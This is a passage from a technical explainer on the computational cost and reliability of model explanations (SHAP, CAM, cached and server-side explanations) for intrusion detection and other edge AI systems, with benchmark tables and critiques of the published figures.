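| Explanation time relative to prediction | 13,026 times | 28,217 times | 358 times |
| Predicting one record | 0.05 ms | 14 ms | 0.27 ms |
| Explaining one record | 1.3 ms | 126 ms | 3.3 ms |
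| Explanation time relative to prediction | 25 times | 9 times | 12 times |

Explaining the forest took 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost, probably in large part because the forest's trees can be 20 levels deep and XGBoost's only 8. Tolay projects that, at these speeds, explaining a larger test set of 3.1 million records would take 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost.

The ratio of 28,217 overstates how much longer explaining would take than predicting on a gateway that handles records one at a time. For a single record, explaining takes nine times as long as predicting. The ratio rises with more records because the forest predicts 5,000 in less than twice the time it needs for one, while the explanation time grows with every record. The absolute times are therefore more useful than the ratios. For 5,000 records, the explanation times for the decision tree and XGBoost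 differ by only about four seconds, although the decision tree's ratio is much higher.

Tolay took these measurements on a PC with a ten-core processor and 32 GB of memory, so a gateway would probably be slower. Tolay ran the 5,000-record test only once per model, but for the forest, repeated runs with 1,000 records gave a similar time per record, so the large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The forest takes up 22 MB, too much for the microcontroller's 2 MB of storage, while the other two models take up less than 1 MB each.

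To test stability, Tolay slightly altered nine traffic measurements, such as packet rate and size, in 100 records. The typical change was about 1% of the spread of the middle half of values. Tolay kept only alterations that left the predicted class unchanged and moved the attack probability by at most 0.05. Tolay then compared the five most important features before and after each alteration. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If one of the five features is replaced, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

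| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of the top five | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Average correlation of the full rankings | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average shift in the attributions (normalised) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

XGBoost took the least computation to explain, but its top five features changed the most, with a median overlap of 0.67 compared with 1 for the other two models. In all three models, the attributions shifted more for attacks than for harmless traffic (0.14 against 0.05 for the forest), and a security analyst is most likely to read the explanations for attacks. Some of XGBoost's shifts may be correct, since its behaviour may change more between similar inputs.

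### Explaining only some cases

A detector can save computing by explaining only the records that matter most. Tolay tried several rules on the balanced test set. Explaining only predicted attacks cut the number of explanations by about 51%, but left out every missed attack, because the model had classified those as harmless. Explaining only uncertain predictions, with an attack probability between 40% and 60%, cut the number by over 99.5% but covered almost none of the attacks. The model was confident that many of the missed attacks were harmless, so this rule skipped them too.

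Tolay settled on the rule of explaining every predicted attack and any other record whose attack probability exceeds a very low threshold. Tolay set the threshold on separate data so that the rule would cover 90% or 95% of the attacks the model missed. For XGBoost with the 95% target, the threshold was 0.65%. The table shows the share of explanations the rule skips.

| Model | 90% target, half the traffic attacks | 95% target, half the traffic attacks | 90% target, 95% of the traffic attacks | 95% target, 95% of the traffic attacks |
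|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 28.4% | 15.2% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Random forest | 31.2% | 22.6% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| XGBoost | 32.2% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

The savings nearly vanish in the last two columns, where almost every record is an attack that the rule has to explain. Most networks have the opposite mix, and the published figures are enough to estimate what would happen there. With the 95% target and balanced traffic, the rule explained 76.5% of all records for XGBoost and 99.9% of the attacks, so it must have explained about 53% of the harmless records. If a share *a* of the traffic consists of attacks, the share explained is

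$$0.999\,a + 0.532\,(1-a)$$

If 95% of the inputs are attacks, this saves about 2.5%, close to the reported figure. If only 1% are attacks, it saves 46%. In that second case, explaining only predicted attacks would save almost 99%, but would again leave out every missed attack.

Explaining a missed attack helps only if someone notices it. If 1% of records are attacks, only about one in 2,000 of the explained records that XGBoost classified as harmless would be an attack, so no analyst could read enough of them to find it. The rule makes more sense if another program searches the explanations for suspicious patterns, but Tolay did not test this.

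Switching from the forest to XGBoost would cut the explanation time by 99.8%, far more than any of these rules except explaining only uncertain predictions. It would also double the false alarm rate, from 0.23% to 0.46% of harmless records.

### Cheaper explanations on a microcontroller

In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) looked for explanation methods that would fit on a microcontroller running a skin-lesion classifier. They assumed 512 kB of working memory and reserved 128 kB for the system and running programs and 200 kB for the model, which left 184 kB for explanations.

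The main candidate was class activation mapping (CAM), a predecessor of Grad-CAM that does not use gradients. CAM combines feature maps that the network has already computed, so it needs neither a second run nor a backward pass. In this case it produces a 7 × 7 grid and needs an estimated 28 kB.

The researchers tested 67 versions, many of which shrink or simplify the grid. They measured fidelity by blurring and restoring the regions each map marked as important, and stability by shifting the photograph slightly and adding noise.

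| Size of the map | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 cells | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 6 × 6 cells | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 4 × 4 cells | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| One cell | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A map with one cell marks the whole photograph evenly, so it is perfectly stable but gives a doctor no information. The fidelity scores are relative because Dehghani and colleagues scaled each component against the 67 versions. A score of 0.94 therefore means that the full map was among the best of these, not that it was 94% faithful. Shrinking the map also had little benefit for the device, because the full version already fitted into the 184 kB.

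Dehghani and colleagues timed their method on their own system, not on a microcontroller. Predicting and mapping 16 images took about 45 milliseconds, and the simplified versions they list added at most 0.2 milliseconds. They did not measure energy use or show the maps to doctors. The classifier labelled only 67% of the test images correctly, so about a third of its maps would explain a wrong diagnosis.

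Grouping features is another way to reduce computation. *ShaTS* (2025) computes Shapley values for whole sensors in a factory instead of for every reading. Ten sensors with 20 readings each give 200 features, which have too many subsets to list. Grouping the readings by sensor leaves only 1,024 subsets. In its experiments, conventional SHAP often needed more than the 16 GB available on the graphics processor and missed the time limit more often than ShaTS. Grouping loses some detail, because the result can show which sensor was behind an alarm but not which moment mattered.

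### Sending the work to a server

A device that cannot compute an explanation can request one from a server. Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, compared computing explanations on the device and on a server for factory inspection, vehicles and health monitoring, using small computers such as the Raspberry Pi. An explanation took on average 127 milliseconds on the device, 95 in a distant data centre and 68 on a nearby server. The time saved depends on the connection. If the connection is down, the server cannot provide an explanation unless the device stores the input and sends it later.

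The server must use the same model version as the device. Suppose a refrigerated lorry's monitor raises an alarm at a score of 10, and the server has already received an update that the lorry has not. The temperature is 7 °C and the door has been open for 40 minutes. Both versions compare these readings with averages of 4 °C and 5 minutes.

| | Lorry | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | temperature + 0.1 × minutes | 1.3 × temperature + 0.05 × minutes |
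| Score | 11 | 11.1 |
| Temperature's attribution | +3 | +3.9 |
| Open door's attribution | +3.5 | +1.75 |

Both versions raise the alarm with almost the same score, but the server's explanation gives the temperature as the main reason, while the version that made the decision relied mainly on the open door. The driver might then inspect the cooling unit when closing the door would have been the better response. This state mismatch can last for weeks if vehicles install updates only when they return to a depot. The same problem occurs if the device runs a quantized copy and the server explains the full-precision original.

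The server's input can also differ from the device's. Compressing the photograph from 150,000 bytes to 10,000 cuts the transmission from four minutes to 16 seconds, but the compressed image may lack fine details that led to the prediction.

To prevent both mismatches, the device can send a hash of its model file, the exact values the model received and the score. The server then has to keep every model version still in use and recompute the score before explaining it. Allowing the two scores to differ by at most 0.01 would expose the lorry's outdated version, but allowing a difference of 0.2 would miss it. If the exact input is too large to send, a rough explanation from the device may be safer than a precise explanation of a different image.

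### Reusing stored explanations

A server can avoid some of the work by returning an explanation it has already computed for a similar input. Singh and Roy set four conditions for this:

1. The new input lies within a set distance of the stored one.
2. The model makes the same prediction for both.
3. The stored explanation comes from the current model version, or a check has confirmed that it is still valid.
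4. The stored explanation is faithful enough for the new input.

Their program converts the input into a list of numbers called an embedding, using a general-purpose network such as CLIP for images, and looks for the nearest stored embeddings. It then checks whether their explanations meet the conditions for reuse. To check an explanation from an older version of the model, it makes 15 altered copies of the new input and compares the current model's outputs with those the explanation predicts. Fidelity is 1 minus the average difference. If no stored explanation qualifies, the program computes a new one and stores it.

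The system answered in 42 milliseconds on average, compared with 68 on a nearby server without stored explanations. It found a usable explanation for 72% of requests. Average fidelity was 0.923, slightly lower than the 0.945 for explanations computed in the data centre. With models retrained every six hours, fidelity fell to 0.887 when the researchers switched off the check, which gives some idea of how much outdated explanations can reduce fidelity.

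These are the developers' own measurements, and some of them conflict. The paper reports that using 15 altered copies takes 3.2% of the work of a full SHAP explanation, but a full explanation needs over 1,000 copies, so the share should be under 1.5%. It also describes latency as having "decreased" to 51 milliseconds without the check, although the complete system took 42. That average may also hide long waits. If a stored explanation takes 10 milliseconds, the other 28% of requests must average about 124 milliseconds to bring the overall average to 42. Stored explanations from the data centre take longer than 10 milliseconds, so the real gap is probably smaller, but anyone building an application with a strict deadline needs to know the slowest times.

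The approach assumes that similar inputs with the same prediction have similar explanations. Tolay's experiment tested almost the same assumption, and for XGBoost a tiny change in the input typically replaced one of the top five features. The assumption can fail much more badly for the loan model with the deduction for debts above 10, where applicants with debts of 10 and 10.1 should get attributions that differ by 6.1 points. If both have an income of 40, the lender refuses both using the same model version, so the first three conditions hold, but the first applicant's stored explanation is wrong for the second.

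The fourth condition should prevent this, and the check with 15 altered copies would probably catch it, because some copies would have debts on the other side of 10. As published, however, the program runs the check only if the model version has changed. Otherwise it looks up the fidelity recorded for the stored explanation, and that figure describes the earlier applicant's case. Running the check for every reused explanation would fix this but would add 15 runs of the model each time.

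A good result can still be misleading. If a model's confidence stays between 0.97 and 0.99 for all the altered copies, an explanation that always predicts 0.98 has a fidelity of at least 0.99, whichever features it lists. An average over fifteen copies is also imprecise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average has a standard error of 0.1/√15 ≈ 0.026, and an explanation with a true fidelity of 0.90 would pass a threshold of 0.92 about one time in five.

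Counterfactuals are even less suitable for reuse, and Singh and Roy did not test them. In the original loan model, "an income of 44 would have been enough" is true for an applicant with a debt of 10, but someone with a debt of 10.5 would need 45. The server can check whether a stored counterfactual holds for a new applicant by running the model once.

Reusing an explanation only for an identical input avoids the assumption. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) describes both kinds of reuse for language models, and notes that an answer retrieved by similarity may only resemble the true one. Identical inputs can be common. Before training, Tolay removed exact duplicates, which made up 55% of the valid records. Explaining each distinct record once would therefore have avoided computing 55% of the explanations on the raw data, without loss of fidelity. But storing 39 four-byte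 attributions for each of the 21 million distinct records takes about 3.3 GB, and a smaller store would avoid less computation.

Singh and Roy point out that stored explanations may also reveal information about the people they were computed for. Their system does not help the smallest devices, because they expect its software to struggle with less than 1 GB of memory, which is about 2,000 times what the microcontroller has.

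### Acting before the explanation is ready

An intrusion detector that waits for an explanation before it blocks an attack gives the attacker more time. A flood of 100,000 packets a second would deliver 12,600 packets in the 126 milliseconds it took to explain one record with the forest on a PC.

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) proposes that the gateway act first and explain afterwards. A model estimates the risk, and a separate program with fixed rules chooses a limited response, such as slowing a camera's traffic for a few minutes. Meanwhile, the gateway computes the explanation and attaches it to the alert, so that an administrator can extend or cancel the restriction. For devices such as medical monitors, where a wrong block could hurt someone, a person may have to approve the response first. The paper presents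 a design but no measurements, so it does not show how well this would work.

Attackers can also exploit the delay by triggering alerts faster than they can be explained. At about seven explanations a second, the forest would keep up on an ordinary day. If an attacker causes 100 alerts a second for one minute, about 5,600 remain in the queue, and clearing them takes 13 minutes. A five-minute restriction could expire before the administrator can read why the gateway imposed it. Tolay suggests explaining only selected events and limiting the number of alerts, which protects the gateway but lets an attacker hide an important event among many unimportant ones.

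An explanation computed 13 minutes later also has to describe the original decision. The proposed log includes the model version, the risk score and relevant details of the traffic. The gateway should save the exact feature values too, because the camera's traffic may look completely different by then.
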